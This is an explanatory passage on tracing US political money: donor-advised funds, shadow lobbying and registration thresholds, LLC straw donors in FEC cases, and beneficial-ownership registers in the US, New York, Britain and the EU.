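The owner could have hidden the gift from the public without DonorsTrust, because charities generally remove donors' names from the public copies of their returns. The fund mostly affects what E and the IRS know, and it matters most to donors who would otherwise use a private foundation.

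| Record | Direct gift to E | Gift through a private foundation | Gift through DonorsTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tax returns | Do not name the owner | Name the owner, the foundation and E | Name DonorsTrust and E |
| E's confidential report to the IRS | Names the owner | Names the foundation | Names DonorsTrust |
| E's own records | Name the owner | Name the foundation | Name DonorsTrust, and the owner only if the owner agrees |

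DonorsTrust does not have to tell the IRS about the owner's gift. A charity with broad public support generally reports only donors who gave more than 2 percent of its contributions that year, and $600,000 is below that threshold for a sponsor as large as DonorsTrust. Even if DonorsTrust did report the gift, its routine filings would not connect it to E. A leak of E's donor list would name DonorsTrust, not the owner. When a congressional committee asked Matthew Whitaker who had funded the nonprofit he ran before becoming acting attorney general, he claimed not to know because the money had come through a donor-advised fund.

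Matching the dates and amounts of contributions and grants rarely helps trace a grant to its donor. Federal law sets no deadline for paying out money in a donor-advised fund, so a donor could fund an account in 2020 and recommend a grant in 2026. Sponsors also handle very large sums. TaxProf Blog quotes 2024 figures of 3.56 million accounts holding $326 billion, with $90 billion in new contributions and $65 billion in grants.

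A donor-advised fund can also let E avoid identifying its main funder. A charity that depends on one wealthy donor may count as a private foundation, which must publicly name its contributors. Flannery and Mittendorf (2025) explain in *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?* that grants from these funds can help a charity pass the public support test and avoid that classification. E could then appear to have broad support even though one person supplied most of its money.

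### How often these funds support politically active charities

Flannery and Mittendorf compared grants from donor-advised fund sponsors with other private contributions, using charities' electronic tax returns from 2020 to 2022. They counted a charity as politically engaged if it spent more than 1 percent of its budget on lobbying, reported campaign activity or had an affiliate that engaged in campaigns. The 1.2 percent of charities that met this definition received 5.9 percent of the sponsors' grant money and 3.6 percent of other private contributions, a ratio of nearly 1.7 to 1.

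The gap was larger for groups that the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organization, lists as hate or antigovernment groups. The sponsors supported them at 3.5 times the rate of other donors and supplied more than a quarter of their contributions. This result depends partly on the center's judgment, and critics accuse it of political bias in compiling the list.

These figures do not measure how much of the money went to politics. The Environmental Defense Fund counted as politically engaged in 2022 because it spent $6.5 million on lobbying, or 2.4 percent of its budget, and had an affiliate active in campaigns. A grant for its scientific research would count in full. People with donor-advised funds may also be richer and more interested in policy than the average donor, and might support the same groups even if the funds did not exist.

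Private foundations provide better evidence that donors value secrecy. A foundation already offers a tax deduction and control over grants, so it gains little by sending money through a donor-advised fund. One advantage is that its public return then names only the fund's sponsor, rather than the charity that ultimately receives the money. Flannery and Mittendorf found that sponsors that received more of their money from private foundations gave a larger share of their grants to politically engaged charities. This is consistent with foundations avoiding disclosure, but the data cover sponsors as a whole and do not follow a foundation's money through a particular account. Foundations may also use these grants to meet their duty to pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year.

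### From a charity to a 501(c)(4) group

Charitable money can also support C, the social welfare group in the main example, even though C gives to a super PAC. A charity may make a grant to a 501(c)(4) group if it ensures that the group uses the money for charitable, nonpolitical purposes, usually through a written agreement that restricts the grant. The charitable arms of the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Rifle Association have funded their 501(c)(4) affiliates. Some sponsors of donor-advised funds also make grants to 501(c)(4) groups directly.

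Suppose E receives the owner's $600,000 from DonorsTrust and grants $530,000 of it to C for research on electricity prices. C cannot lawfully pass this money to D. But if C had planned to pay for the research anyway, the grant frees the same amount of its other money for politics.

The grant also helps C keep its tax status. Together with B's $600,000, it gives C $1.13 million to spend, so the $500,000 gift to D is 44 percent of the total, within the informal 49 percent limit. The owner has made the gift to D easier to defend without paying for any of it, and has taken a charitable deduction that a gift to C would not have allowed.

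An investigator could use tax returns to trace grants to C back to E, and grants to E back to DonorsTrust, where the public trail ends. Researchers using the same method have shown that donor-advised funds supported groups opposed to action on climate change, but they could not identify the account holders.

### The dispute over anonymity

Supporters of anonymous giving say most of it is unrelated to politics. Howard Husock of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, studied 2020 grants from the five largest sponsors, which held 53 percent of the money in donor-advised funds. According to Capital Research Center, 4.3 percent of the grants were anonymous, and 12 percent of those may have supported work on public policy. Many of the rest went to organizations such as the Red Cross and the Salvation Army. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Anonymous DAF Giving is Hardly Controversial*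 argues that laws discouraging such gifts would reduce support for people in need.

These numbers are weak evidence about political secrecy. A charity may learn whom to thank from a grant that is not anonymous in this sense, but public filings still omit the donor's name. The five sponsors did not include DonorsTrust. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Few Donor-Advised Fund Grants Are Anonymous, Controversial, Study Says* reported that the sponsors supplied their data on the condition that Husock publish only combined totals. Outsiders therefore cannot check individual grants.

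The stronger case for privacy is that donors to unpopular causes may face harassment, whatever their politics. Flannery and Mittendorf accept that some donors have legitimate reasons to remain anonymous. They are concerned that the public subsidizes these gifts through the tax deduction but cannot see who is funding political organizations. The privacy argument is weakest for private foundations, since Congress has already decided that they should disclose their contributors and grants.

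Existing rules on donor-advised funds focus on how sponsors use the money. Since 2006, federal law has imposed a 20 percent tax on sponsors that make grants from these funds to individuals or for noncharitable purposes. In November 2023, the Treasury proposed regulations that defined which accounts and grants the law covers but would not have required sponsors to name the donor behind each grant. A 2021 bill and later budget proposals from the Biden administration addressed foundations that use donor-advised funds to meet their payout requirement. The Sixth Circuit's ruling on charities' donor reports left in place sponsors' duty to report their own large donors to the IRS.

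Flannery and Mittendorf describe proposals to make sponsors report major donors and grants for each account, at least to the IRS. The IRS could then connect the owner's $600,000 to E, but journalists could do so only if the reports were public.

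## Using lobbying reports and finding unregistered lobbying

Besides funding C, trade association B lobbies Congress on electricity bills, and this lobbying leaves a separate public record. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbying firms and organizations that employ their own lobbyists must register with Congress and report every quarter. The reports are due 20 days after the quarter ends, so an investigator can read them long before B's tax return. The reports sometimes link an association to the member companies that help direct its lobbying, which the tax return does not.

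### What a quarterly report contains

The client is the person or organization that pays for the lobbying. If B hires an outside firm, the firm files a report naming B as its client. If B also has lobbyists on staff, B files its own report and includes the firm's fees in its expenses, so adding the two reports would count the fees twice.

The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), from the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, says the firm must name its lobbyists, the houses of Congress and agencies they contacted, and the specific issues they lobbied on, with any bill numbers. The firm must also describe any foreign entity's interest in those issues, though a separate law covers agents of foreign governments. It rounds its income from B to the nearest $10,000, so income of $5,700 appears as $10,000. Income below $5,000 appears only as a ticked box.

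The firm does not have to name the officials it met or state what it asked them to do. Its report might show that it lobbied the Senate on a bill to cap electricity prices, but a reader could not tell whether B supported the cap or whether anyone spoke to Senator Smith. If an official asks, anyone lobbying them in person or by phone must name the client, but that answer does not go into a public report.

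Lobbyists' former government jobs are easy to miss because a firm must list the senior government and congressional positions a lobbyist held in the previous 20 years only when the lobbyist first appears for a client. In *Revolving door lobbyists and interest representation*, LaPira and Thomas (2014) matched the biographies of about 1,600 registered lobbyists to almost 50,000 quarterly reports and concluded that this rule effectively hides the movement of people between government and lobbying. *Shadow Lobbyists and the Revolving Door* (The Monkey Cage, 2013) reports that 52 percent of the same sample had worked for the federal government. An investigator should therefore check the original registration as well as the latest report.

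Lobbyists and their employers also report political contributions twice a year, including payments to organizations named after members of Congress. A company must report its own contributions and those of any political committee it controls, so a gift from a separate foundation, like the Walmart Foundation's grant to the Joe Baca Foundation, may not appear.

Reported lobbying spending passed $5 billion for the first time in 2025. Sullivan and Ngo, in *Lobbying firms took in a record $5 billion in 2025*, put it at $5.08 billion, up 11 percent after inflation, while Bloomberg Government's *Annual Top Lobbying Firms Report Reveals $5.3 Billion Industry Spending in 2025* gives a slightly higher total. The full figure for 2026 won't be available until the fourth-quarter reports, which are due in January. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold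 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

Many large companies never appear in these reports. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) examined 836 companies that had belonged to the S&P 500 at some point since 2008 and did not find 185 of them in the Senate's lobbying data. Some may not lobby, while others may leave it to their trade associations or pay people who do not register as lobbyists.

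### Who must register

A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic message to a covered official on a client's behalf about matters such as legislation or federal policy. Covered officials include members of Congress, their staff, White House staff and senior political appointees, but not most career civil servants, even senior ones. Lobbying activity includes these contacts and any research, planning or coordination that supports them.

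A lobbyist is an individual who meets three conditions:

- A client pays for the person's services.
- The person makes more than one lobbying contact for that client.
- Lobbying activity takes up at least 20 percent of the time the person spends working for that client over any three-month period.

Because the definition covers individuals, it is unclear how it would apply to contacts made by an AI system.

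A firm that employs a lobbyist does not have to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less for lobbying in a quarter. An organization with its own lobbyists is exempt if its total lobbying expenses are $16,000 or less. These thresholds took effect in January 2025, the first increase for firms since 2013, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025).

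Suppose B hires a self-employed consultant who charges $400 an hour. The consultant must register in only one of these cases.

| Work for B in three months | Contacts | Lobbying share of time | Lobbying income | Must the consultant register? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of lobbying, 80 of other work | 2 | 20% | $8,000 | Yes |
| 20 hours of lobbying, 100 of other work | 2 | 17% | $8,000 | No |
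| 60 hours of lobbying, 40 of other work | 1 | 60% | $24,000 | No, unless a second contact is planned |
| 8 hours of lobbying, 32 of other work | 2 | 20% | $3,200 | No |

So the consultant can do the same 20 hours of lobbying without registering by taking on 20 more hours of other work for B. Consultants calculate these shares themselves, and nobody routinely checks them.

A larger firm can also divide the work between people. In the guidance's example, a lawyer contacts officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying, while a colleague spends 25 percent of his time for the client on lobbying but contacts no officials. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, however much the client pays.

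### Members that help direct the lobbying

B's registration may name A. A registrant must list any organization that contributes more than $5,000 to the lobbying in a quarter and actively participates in planning, supervising or controlling it. A's dues meet the first condition, and A meets the second if one of its executives sits on the committee that sets B's lobbying strategy. If A only pays dues, attends the annual meeting and answers occasional technical questions, B does not have to list it. A listing would show that A helps run B's lobbying, but not that A pays B $1 million a year.

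Before 2007, this duty covered only organizations that largely controlled the lobbying. Congress extended it that year to active participants, in a law that also required more frequent reports. The National Association of Manufacturers sued, arguing that the wording was vague and that disclosure would discourage its members from taking part. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. Taylor* (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule. It found that the public has a strong interest in knowing who pays for and directs lobbying, and that the association had not shown a real risk of reprisals against its members.

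Companies in a coalition can still go unnamed in lobbying filings. The coalition counts as the client even if it isn't a legal entity, and a lobbying firm can register it under a made-up name. If 20 companies each paid the coalition exactly $5,000 a quarter, they could fund $400,000 of lobbying a year without being named, even if all 20 helped plan the lobbying.

An association can also link to a web page that lists its members or contributors instead of naming the active ones. It must still name any member that controls a substantial part of the lobbying, which the guidance generally takes to mean 20 percent. If B uses this option, A's name may appear among hundreds of others, with nothing to show that A helps direct the lobbying.

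Few registrants report such participants. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined 101 quarterly reports and interviewed the lobbyists responsible for them. Four lobbyists said they worked with participating organizations, and one of them had not disclosed it. GAO had to rely on the lobbyists' answers because no independent source could confirm them.

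### Campaigns aimed at the public

C's advertisement about Senator Smith and the electric bill ends with "Call and complain." This is grassroots lobbying, which tries to influence officials by persuading the public to contact them. The act does not count it as lobbying activity, so C does not have to register if it does nothing else to influence Congress.

The costs can be missing from lobbying reports even when the sponsor is registered. In another example from the guidance, a company wants a highway bypass and pays for a lobbying plan and for advertisements urging residents to contact their representatives. The company must include the cost of the plan in its reported expenses, but not the fees for placing the ads.

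B may instead calculate its lobbying expenses under tax law, which counts grassroots campaigns and lobbying of state governments. B must then include those costs in its total, but the report does not list them separately. Each report shows which method the organization used, so an investigator should check the method before comparing organizations or years.

If B uses the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definitions, its tax return can help reveal spending missing from its quarterly lobbying reports. Suppose those reports add up to $2.5 million for the year, while the return shows the $4 million B spent on lobbying and politics. B's grant to C accounts for $600,000 of the $1.5 million difference. The other $900,000 probably went to grassroots campaigns, state lobbying or other election work. This is only an estimate, because the two laws also cover different executive branch officials.

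### Counting the people who do not register

Shadow lobbying is paid work to influence government by people who are not registered, whether or not the law requires them to be. The political scientists Timothy LaPira and Herschel Thomas tried to measure it using Lobbyists.info, a commercial directory with 31,967 entries in 2012. They drew a random sample of 367 people, and research assistants looked up each person's current and past jobs online. They then removed federal employees and election professionals, and this left 285 people whose paid work involved influencing policy. LaPira's slides, *Shadow Lobbyists*, give the results.

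| Status in 2012 | People in sample | Share | Estimate for whole directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered and active | 136 | 47.7% | 11,850 |
| Registered but inactive | 52 | 18.2% | 4,531 |
| Unregistered | 97 | 34.0% | 8,452 |

About 52 percent therefore reported no lobbying that year. The estimate of 11,850 active lobbyists is close to the actual number, 12,389, which suggests that the sample represented registered lobbyists well. No official count exists to check the other two estimates against.

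LaPira (2013), in *How much lobbying is there in Washington?*, estimated how much lobbying spending went unreported in 2012. Reported spending that year averaged about $268,500 per active lobbyist. Applying that average to the nearly 13,000 people who reported nothing adds about $3.5 billion, for a total of $6.7 billion.

The estimate of the number of people is much stronger than the estimate of money, which assumes that a person who reports no lobbying accounts for as much spending as one who does. Many of the people who reported none may have spent most of their time on research or public relations. Some of the $3.5 billion may also duplicate reported spending, because a registered organization must include the cost of lobbying by all its employees, including those who do not qualify as lobbyists.

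Other estimates are higher still. The political scientist James Thurber estimated lobbying spending at more than $9 billion a year, compared with an official figure of $3.2 billion for 2013, according to The Nation's *Where Have All the Lobbyists Gone?*. Lee Drutman, then at the Sunlight Foundation, an open-government group, thought the true figure was at least twice the official one. These experts agree that much spending goes unreported, but their estimates differ by billions of dollars.

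Former federal employees were more likely to report their lobbying than people who had never worked in the federal government, though 41 percent of the former employees did not report theirs. Former congressional employees reported more often than former agency employees. LaPira thinks people regard work on a bill as lobbying but not work on the regulations that follow. The act encourages this distinction because talking to the career civil servants who draft a regulation does not count as a lobbying contact.

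### What unregistered former officials bring to a firm

Tom Daschle, the former Senate Democratic leader, joined the law firm Alston & Bird as a policy adviser after leaving Congress. The firm's lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005, but Daschle did not register as a lobbyist until 2016.

d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2023), in a paper also called *Shadow Lobbyists*, tested whether revenue usually rises when such people arrive. They focused on 129 large lobbying firms from 1998 to 2012 and identified 43 former members of Congress and congressional staff who had joined without registering. Comparing the same firms before and after these arrivals, the researchers found that revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent. The increase came when the person joined. Unregistered employees who had never worked in Congress had no similar effect, so it was probably not just a result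 of having more staff.

The increase was about as large as the median registered lobbyist brings. If the former officials were obeying the 20 percent rule, they achieved this with a small fraction of the working time. d'Este and colleagues conclude that the former officials were either exceptionally productive or, in many cases, breaking the rule.

A more innocent explanation is also possible: a former senator may attract clients and leave registered colleagues to do the lobbying. The comparison with other employees cannot rule this out, because those employees had no political reputation to attract clients. The study therefore shows that unregistered former officials are valuable to lobbying firms, but not how many should have registered.

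d'Este and colleagues value these people's contribution at $149 million, about 1.8 percent of large firms' revenue. Unlike LaPira's $3.5 billion, this is money that the firms reported. The reports leave out the names of the unregistered people who helped bring it in.

The number of people influencing policy without registering as lobbyists grew quickly from 2007, when Congress tightened the rules on former members and staff who become lobbyists. The Obama administration later restricted its hiring of recent lobbyists, which gave people another reason not to register. A study described in Roll Call's *Lobbying Without a Trace* (2013) concluded that much of the apparent decline in lobbying came from people who had stopped registering but still influenced policy as advisers.

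### Audits, referrals and penalties

GAO's latest annual audit of lobbying reports, published on June 30, 2026, covered reports from the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. GAO estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of the quarterly reports it studied. About 22 percent of those reports may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's past government job, and 7 percent of contribution reports omitted at least one contribution.

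These results describe only people who file. Congress does not require GAO to look for unregistered lobbyists or to check whether a report covers all of a client's lobbying. The compliance rate can therefore be high even when there is a great deal of shadow lobbying.

Enforcement has the same limitation. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate write to registrants who miss a report. If a registrant does not respond properly within 60 days, they refer the case to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. They had referred 12,391 missing reports from 2016 through 2025, and lobbyists had filed about 46 percent of them by December 2025. Many of the rest involve people who no longer work for the firm.

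A violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $200,000, and a criminal conviction up to five years in prison. The office reported no civil or criminal action against lobbyists in 2025. It has one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals for this work, and its officials told GAO they had enough resources. News emerged in 2015 that the Carmen Group, a lobbying firm, had agreed to pay $125,000 for failing to report lobbying and contributions, but such cases are rare.

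The latest amendment that GAO lists, from 2018, requires lobbyists to disclose convictions for crimes such as bribery and fraud. GAO checked the records of 247 lobbyists and found no convictions that they should have disclosed. The amendment did not change the tests for who must register.

### The case against wider registration

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and a registration law can discourage people from exercising that right. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court interpreted an earlier lobbying law narrowly to avoid constitutional problems. A law that covered every paid adviser would apply to people who never speak to an official.

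The dispute over Newt Gingrich shows how hard it is to decide which advisers lobbying rules should cover. The mortgage company Freddie Mac paid the former House speaker's firm an estimated $1.65 million over five and a half years. Critics called this lobbying, while Gingrich described himself as a strategic adviser who drew on his expertise as a historian. If he contacted no officials for the company, requiring him to register would mean regulating people who only give advice.

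Wider registration could also burden small groups. A charity director who calls a few congressional offices might have to track hours and file reports every quarter. In GAO's interviews, 85 of 95 lobbyists said the quarterly requirements were very or somewhat easy to meet, but all of them were already registered. The burden is a weaker argument against dropping only the 20 percent test, because the $3,500 and $16,000 thresholds would still exempt many small groups, and advisers who made no contacts would still not have to register.

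More people might also arrange their work to avoid the rules, especially if registering made it harder to get a government job. LaPira and Thomas suggest making officials responsible for some of the disclosure. If officials had to disclose their meetings, the public could see who had met them, even if those visitors spent little time lobbying.

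## Finding the owner behind a company that gives

When a nonprofit such as C funds a super PAC, an investigator can at least read its tax return. Suppose D's next report also lists $250,000 from F Holdings, an unknown limited liability company (LLC). F's tax return is confidential, and its owner may have formed it online in a day without telling the state who owns it. In *"Gray Money" Is Fueling a Bipartisan Arms Race for Control of Congress*, Shaw (2026) found that super PACs and similar committees had received roughly $140 million by late August from LLCs and investment vehicles that disclosed only a company name. Some of those companies are easy to link to an owner, such as George Soros's Geosor Corporation, but many are not.

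### Searching the public record

D's report gives F's address and the date of the gift. The investigator looks F up in the business register of the state in that address, which usually lists F's formation date and its registered agent, the person or firm that accepts legal papers for it. Some states also list managers. Wyoming does not require a company to disclose its managers or its members (the owners of an LLC), according to WyoFile's *Wyoming's ties to super PAC suspected of helping GOP*.

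The search may find nothing, because an owner can form an LLC in any state. When the Center for Public Integrity looked into a $15,000 gift from Boston Holding Co. LLC, which a super PAC had listed at a Boston address, it found no company registered in Massachusetts under that name. The next step would be to search the registers in Delaware, Wyoming and other states popular with shell companies, or to use a site such as OpenCorporates that searches many registers at once.

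The registered agent is a good lead if it is an individual or a small law office. Commercial agents represent thousands of unrelated companies, so sharing one is very weak evidence that two companies are connected.

As with Alaska Headwaters, the formation date often reveals more. The Society of Young Women Scientist and Engineers LLC formed in Hawaii in late November 2019 and gave $150,000 to a super PAC supporting Senator Susan Collins of Maine five weeks later. It had no website, and its registered agent had no apparent business history. Global Energy Producers LLC gave $325,000 to a super PAC supporting President Trump in 2018, also five weeks after forming. In 2020, Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Calls for Investigation of Shell Corporation Donation* argued that neither company had had time to earn that much money.

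The center connected Global Energy Producers to two businessmen, Lev Parnas and Igor Fruman, by looking for shared addresses and employers in state and federal campaign finance records. A donor who lists an obscure LLC as their employer when giving to another campaign can reveal a link that the LLC's own paperwork omits. Federal agents arrested both men in October 2019, and a jury convicted Parnas two years later.

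Property and court records can also supply a name. If F owns a building, somebody signed the deed or mortgage for it. Since December 2022, F has also generally had to identify its members in a court filing if it is in a lawsuit that is in federal court because the parties are from different states, since the members' citizenship counts as the company's. But a shell company that owns no property and has no legal disputes will not appear in these records.

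### When the super PAC should have named the owner

F's owner may belong in D's report anyway. Under FEC rules, who counts as the donor depends mainly on how the LLC pays tax (FEC, *Commission adopts sample donor response form for contributions by LLCs*, 2025).

| F's ownership and tax treatment | Whom D should report for the $250,000 |
|---|---|
| One person owns F, which has not chosen corporate tax treatment | The owner alone |
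| Two people own F 60/40, and it pays tax as a partnership | F and both owners, for $150,000 and $100,000 unless they agree on another split |
| F has chosen to pay tax as a corporation | F alone |

An owner who wants to stay out of D's report can therefore choose to have F taxed as a corporation. This costs little if F is a shell company with no profits. The ban on giving in another person's name still applies, but it is much harder to enforce than a reporting rule.

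D also has to learn F's tax status from F. D meets this duty by making "best efforts" to get the information, which can mean sending F a form after the gift arrives. If F ignores the form, D can report the company's name alone.

For years the commissioners disagreed about whether super PACs and their donors had received fair notice of these rules. In *Statement of Reasons* (2022), four of them, including Dickerson and Walther, declared that notice was now adequate. In that case, two LLCs, Blue Magnolia Investments and Highway 76, had each given $100,000 to the super PAC DefendArizona. After a complaint, DefendArizona asked the companies for the missing information. It then attributed Blue Magnolia's gift to the company's sole owner, Larry Van Tuyl, and refunded Highway 76, whose eligibility it could not establish. The commissioners did not seek a fine because the FEC had never enforced the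 rules in such a case.

Four FEC commissioners adopted a policy in September 2024 that is also lenient. *Statement of Reasons*, by Broussard, Dickerson and colleagues, treated several gifts from LLCs as failures to identify the owner, although the complaints had called them straw donations. An LLC that omits the owner's identity ordinarily won't be punished if it provides it within 30 days, for instance when the super PAC asks. A super PAC that asks and gets no answer won't be punished either. The commissioners wanted an objective test that did not depend on intent, and they reasoned that most LLCs cannot be expected to know campaign finance rules.

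Filing a complaint can be enough to reveal who owns a company. The super PAC Make America Great Again, Again! reported $500,000 from ML Organization LLC in 2021 without saying who was behind the company. According to the FEC, the super PAC added that information after receiving a complaint. The FEC described the company as managing investments for the Pulte family. But an owner can keep quiet until someone asks, and by then the election may be over. The FEC's *Conciliation Agreement* with a Florida super PAC recounts that Tread Standard LLC gave the group $25,000 on Election Day in 2020 without identifying its only member, Stuart Miller. The FEC did not finish its settlement with Tread Standard until March 2025.

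### The straw donor ban

The ban on straw donors, section 30122 of title 52 of the U.S. Code, applies to whoever supplies the money, anyone who knowingly lends their name to the gift and anyone who knowingly accepts it. A company counts as a person, so it can be a straw donor. Companies with a single owner are difficult cases because the money in the company's account legally belongs to the company, but the owner decides how to spend it. Identifying the true donor by control alone could make almost any gift from such a company illegal, but going by legal ownership alone would mean that a shell company could never be a straw donor.

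The FEC faced this problem in several cases it closed in February 2016. Edward Conard, a former colleague of Mitt Romney, wanted to give $1 million to a super PAC supporting Romney's presidential campaign, but feared publicity would endanger his family. His lawyers advised him that an LLC could make the gift. He authorized the formation of W Spann LLC in March 2011 and its contribution in April, and the company dissolved in May. Conard came forward after the press noticed the gift.

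The FEC's lawyers recommended finding that Conard and W Spann had probably broken the law. Three Republican commissioners, Petersen, Hunter and Goodman, disagreed. In *Statement of Reasons* (2016), they argued that companies had only recently gained the right to make such gifts and would lose much of it if the FEC presumed them to be straw donors. They proposed asking whether someone had "intentionally funneled" money through the company to evade the reporting rules. W Spann looks like a clear example, since Conard wanted a company that would keep his name out of the reports. The three still voted to dismiss the case because nobody had known in advance that this would be the test.

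They dismissed a much larger case for the same reason. Specialty Investments Group and its subsidiary, both formed in September 2012, gave just over $12 million to the super PAC FreedomWorks for America that fall. Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that a FreedomWorks board member had promised money on that scale. The companies' founder said that they were real estate businesses and that the super PAC had reported the gifts correctly.

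A court later upheld the dismissals as a lawful use of the FEC's discretion, according to Wiley's *Court Upholds FEC Treatment of LLC Contributions*. In 2018 the commission closed more cases involving gifts made before April 2016, when the three commissioners published their test.

The test is reasonable in principle, since it separates an owner who gives through an ordinary business from one who uses a company as a disguise. But it requires proof of purpose, which is usually in private messages and bank records. The FEC can demand these only after its commissioners vote to investigate, so the commissioners have to base that vote on circumstantial evidence such as dates.

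In a recent case, SQI Limited LLC gave a super PAC $300,000 three months after forming. Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) describes the complaint the group filed, which alleged that the money came from Herzog, a Missouri railway contractor. Herzog replied that SQI was a real business that operated quarries and that affiliated companies had supplied its initial funds. According to the center, every document offered as proof of that business dated from months after the complaint. The FEC's lawyers recommended an investigation, but the commissioners voted 4 to 2 to dismiss the case.

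Three of the four commissioners in the majority accepted that the money belonged to SQI and that SQI had received it for business purposes. That may be true, but an investigation would have been the way to check. Without a quorum, the FEC can't open one now.

### Two gifts that led to prison

The Hawaii company that gave $150,000 to the super PAC supporting Collins turned out to be a front for Navatek, a defense contractor whose chief executive was Martin Kao. Navatek had won an $8 million Navy contract with Collins's help in August 2019. Federal contractors may not contribute to federal elections, even through a super PAC.

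That November, a Navatek executive named Lawrence Lum Kee emailed Kao that they could "set up a new LLC Pretty vaguely" and asked whom to list as its agent and manager. Kao chose the name. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported the exchange and the allegation that Lum Kee wrote the LLC a $150,000 check from the contractor's account. The LLC gave the same amount to the super PAC. State records could show that the LLC was new, but connecting the money to Navatek required the email and the check.

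Kao pleaded guilty in 2022 to charges that also covered smaller gifts to Collins's campaign in relatives' names. In October 2025 a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison, as Honolulu Civil Beat's *Former Hawaiʻi Defense Contractor Gets Prison Time for Illegal Donations* (2025) reported. Kao was already serving 87 months for fraud involving pandemic relief money, and the judge let the sentences run concurrently, so the sentence for the illegal contributions added no prison time. Lum Kee and another executive each received a year's probation. Collins's campaign said it had cooperated with investigators and given up the contributions. The judge said he suspected that many similar cases go undetected.

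Investigators identified Prakazrel "Pras" Michel, a member of the hip-hop group the Fugees, as the owner of SPM 2012 Holdings LLC years before they could show publicly whose money the company had given. In 2012, the company gave $875,000 to Black Men Vote, a super PAC supporting President Obama. After the Center for Public Integrity connected the company to Michel, two watchdog groups filed a complaint, and Michel readily acknowledged directing the gifts. The FEC's lawyers took his openness as a sign that he was not trying to hide and recommended finding no straw donor violation.

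In the FEC's *MUR #6930*, the commissioners split 3 to 3 on finding a violation and 3 to 3 again on finding none. They then closed the case with a letter of caution.

The money came from Jho Low, a Malaysian financier, and federal law bars foreign nationals from contributing to American elections. According to the Justice Department's *Entertainer/Businessman and Malaysian Financier Indicted*, Low sent Michel about $21.6 million in 2012, and Michel directed more than $1 million of it to an independent expenditure committee. In June 2015, while the complaint was pending, Michel told the FEC that he had no reason to conceal the source of his contributions.

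A jury convicted Michel in 2023 of crimes that included this scheme and a separate foreign lobbying campaign. A judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison in November 2025 (CBS News, *Fugees rapper Pras Michel receives 14-year sentence for illegal contributions*). The FEC's case had focused on whether Michel or his company was the donor, but the money came from someone else.

### A federal register the public could never search

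The United States briefly had a central record of who owned companies like F. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on January 1, 2021, required many companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. The reports went to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that combats money laundering. The law counted as a beneficial owner anyone who owned at least 25 percent of a company or exercised substantial control over it. A company had to give each person's name, birth date, address and identity document number.

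A reporter looking for F's owner could not have used this data, because journalists and the public had no right to see it. The law reserved it mainly for national security, intelligence and law enforcement agencies, for financial regulators, and for banks whose customers consented. State and local police needed a court's authorization. FinCEN's access rules covered civil as well as criminal enforcement, so the FEC might have qualified.

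The law also exempted tax-exempt groups, political organizations and large businesses with offices and staff in the United States. B, C and D would never have appeared in the register, and A probably would not have either. F is the kind of company Congress meant the law to cover.

Reporting began on January 1, 2024. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), two federal district courts in Texas then issued orders that blocked the requirement nationwide. The Supreme Court lifted one order in January 2025, and the court that issued the other suspended it in February. FinCEN announced that companies had to report again, but on March 2 the Treasury said it would not enforce the law against American citizens or companies, and an interim rule that month exempted them.

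On August 11, 2026, FinCEN made the exemption permanent in a final rule that took effect three days later. FinCEN also announced that it would delete the information U.S. persons had already reported. Morrison Foerster explains that this one-time deletion also covers domestic companies' data, and that FinCEN plans to give public notice when it has finished.

Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a state must still report their owners to FinCEN, and only the owners who are not U.S. persons. A foreign national who sets up a Delaware LLC therefore reports nothing, even though foreign money in elections is illegal. If F's foreign owner had formed it in Panama and registered it in Delaware, F would have to report the owner's name.

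### New York, Britain and the European Union

New York passed its own LLC Transparency Act in 2023. The original bill would have created a public database of owners, but lawmakers limited access mostly to government agencies before the law took effect on January 1, 2026. The act uses the federal law's definition of a reporting company, so the federal exemption reduced its scope to LLCs formed abroad. Legislators passed a bill to restore coverage of American LLCs, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025.

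New York's campaign finance law is more useful for tracing gifts to state candidates. Since 2019, it has required LLCs that spend money on state politics to identify their direct and indirect owners, whether or not a general register exists.

Britain has had a public register of who controls companies since 2016. Companies must name anyone who holds more than 25 percent of their shares or votes or has significant control in some other way. Anyone can search the register for free, so a reporter could look up a British version of F in minutes.

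The answer could still be false. For years the registrar, Companies House, accepted most filings without checking them. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 owners listed as under the age of two. Many were probably typing errors, but a registrar that missed them would also have missed a plausible false name. Parliament gave Companies House stronger powers to question filings in 2023, and mandatory identity checks for new directors and owners began in November 2025. These checks confirm that the named person exists, but not that this person owns the company or that nobody else is behind it.

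A 2018 European Union directive required member states to open their registers of company owners to the public. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement because unrestricted access interfered too much with owners' privacy and the protection of their personal data. Luxembourg and the Netherlands, among others, quickly closed their registers to the public. The court accepted that journalists and civic groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information, and a 2024 directive gives them a right of access. A reporter covering campaign finance may have to show that a story relates to financial crime.

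### The case for ending the American register

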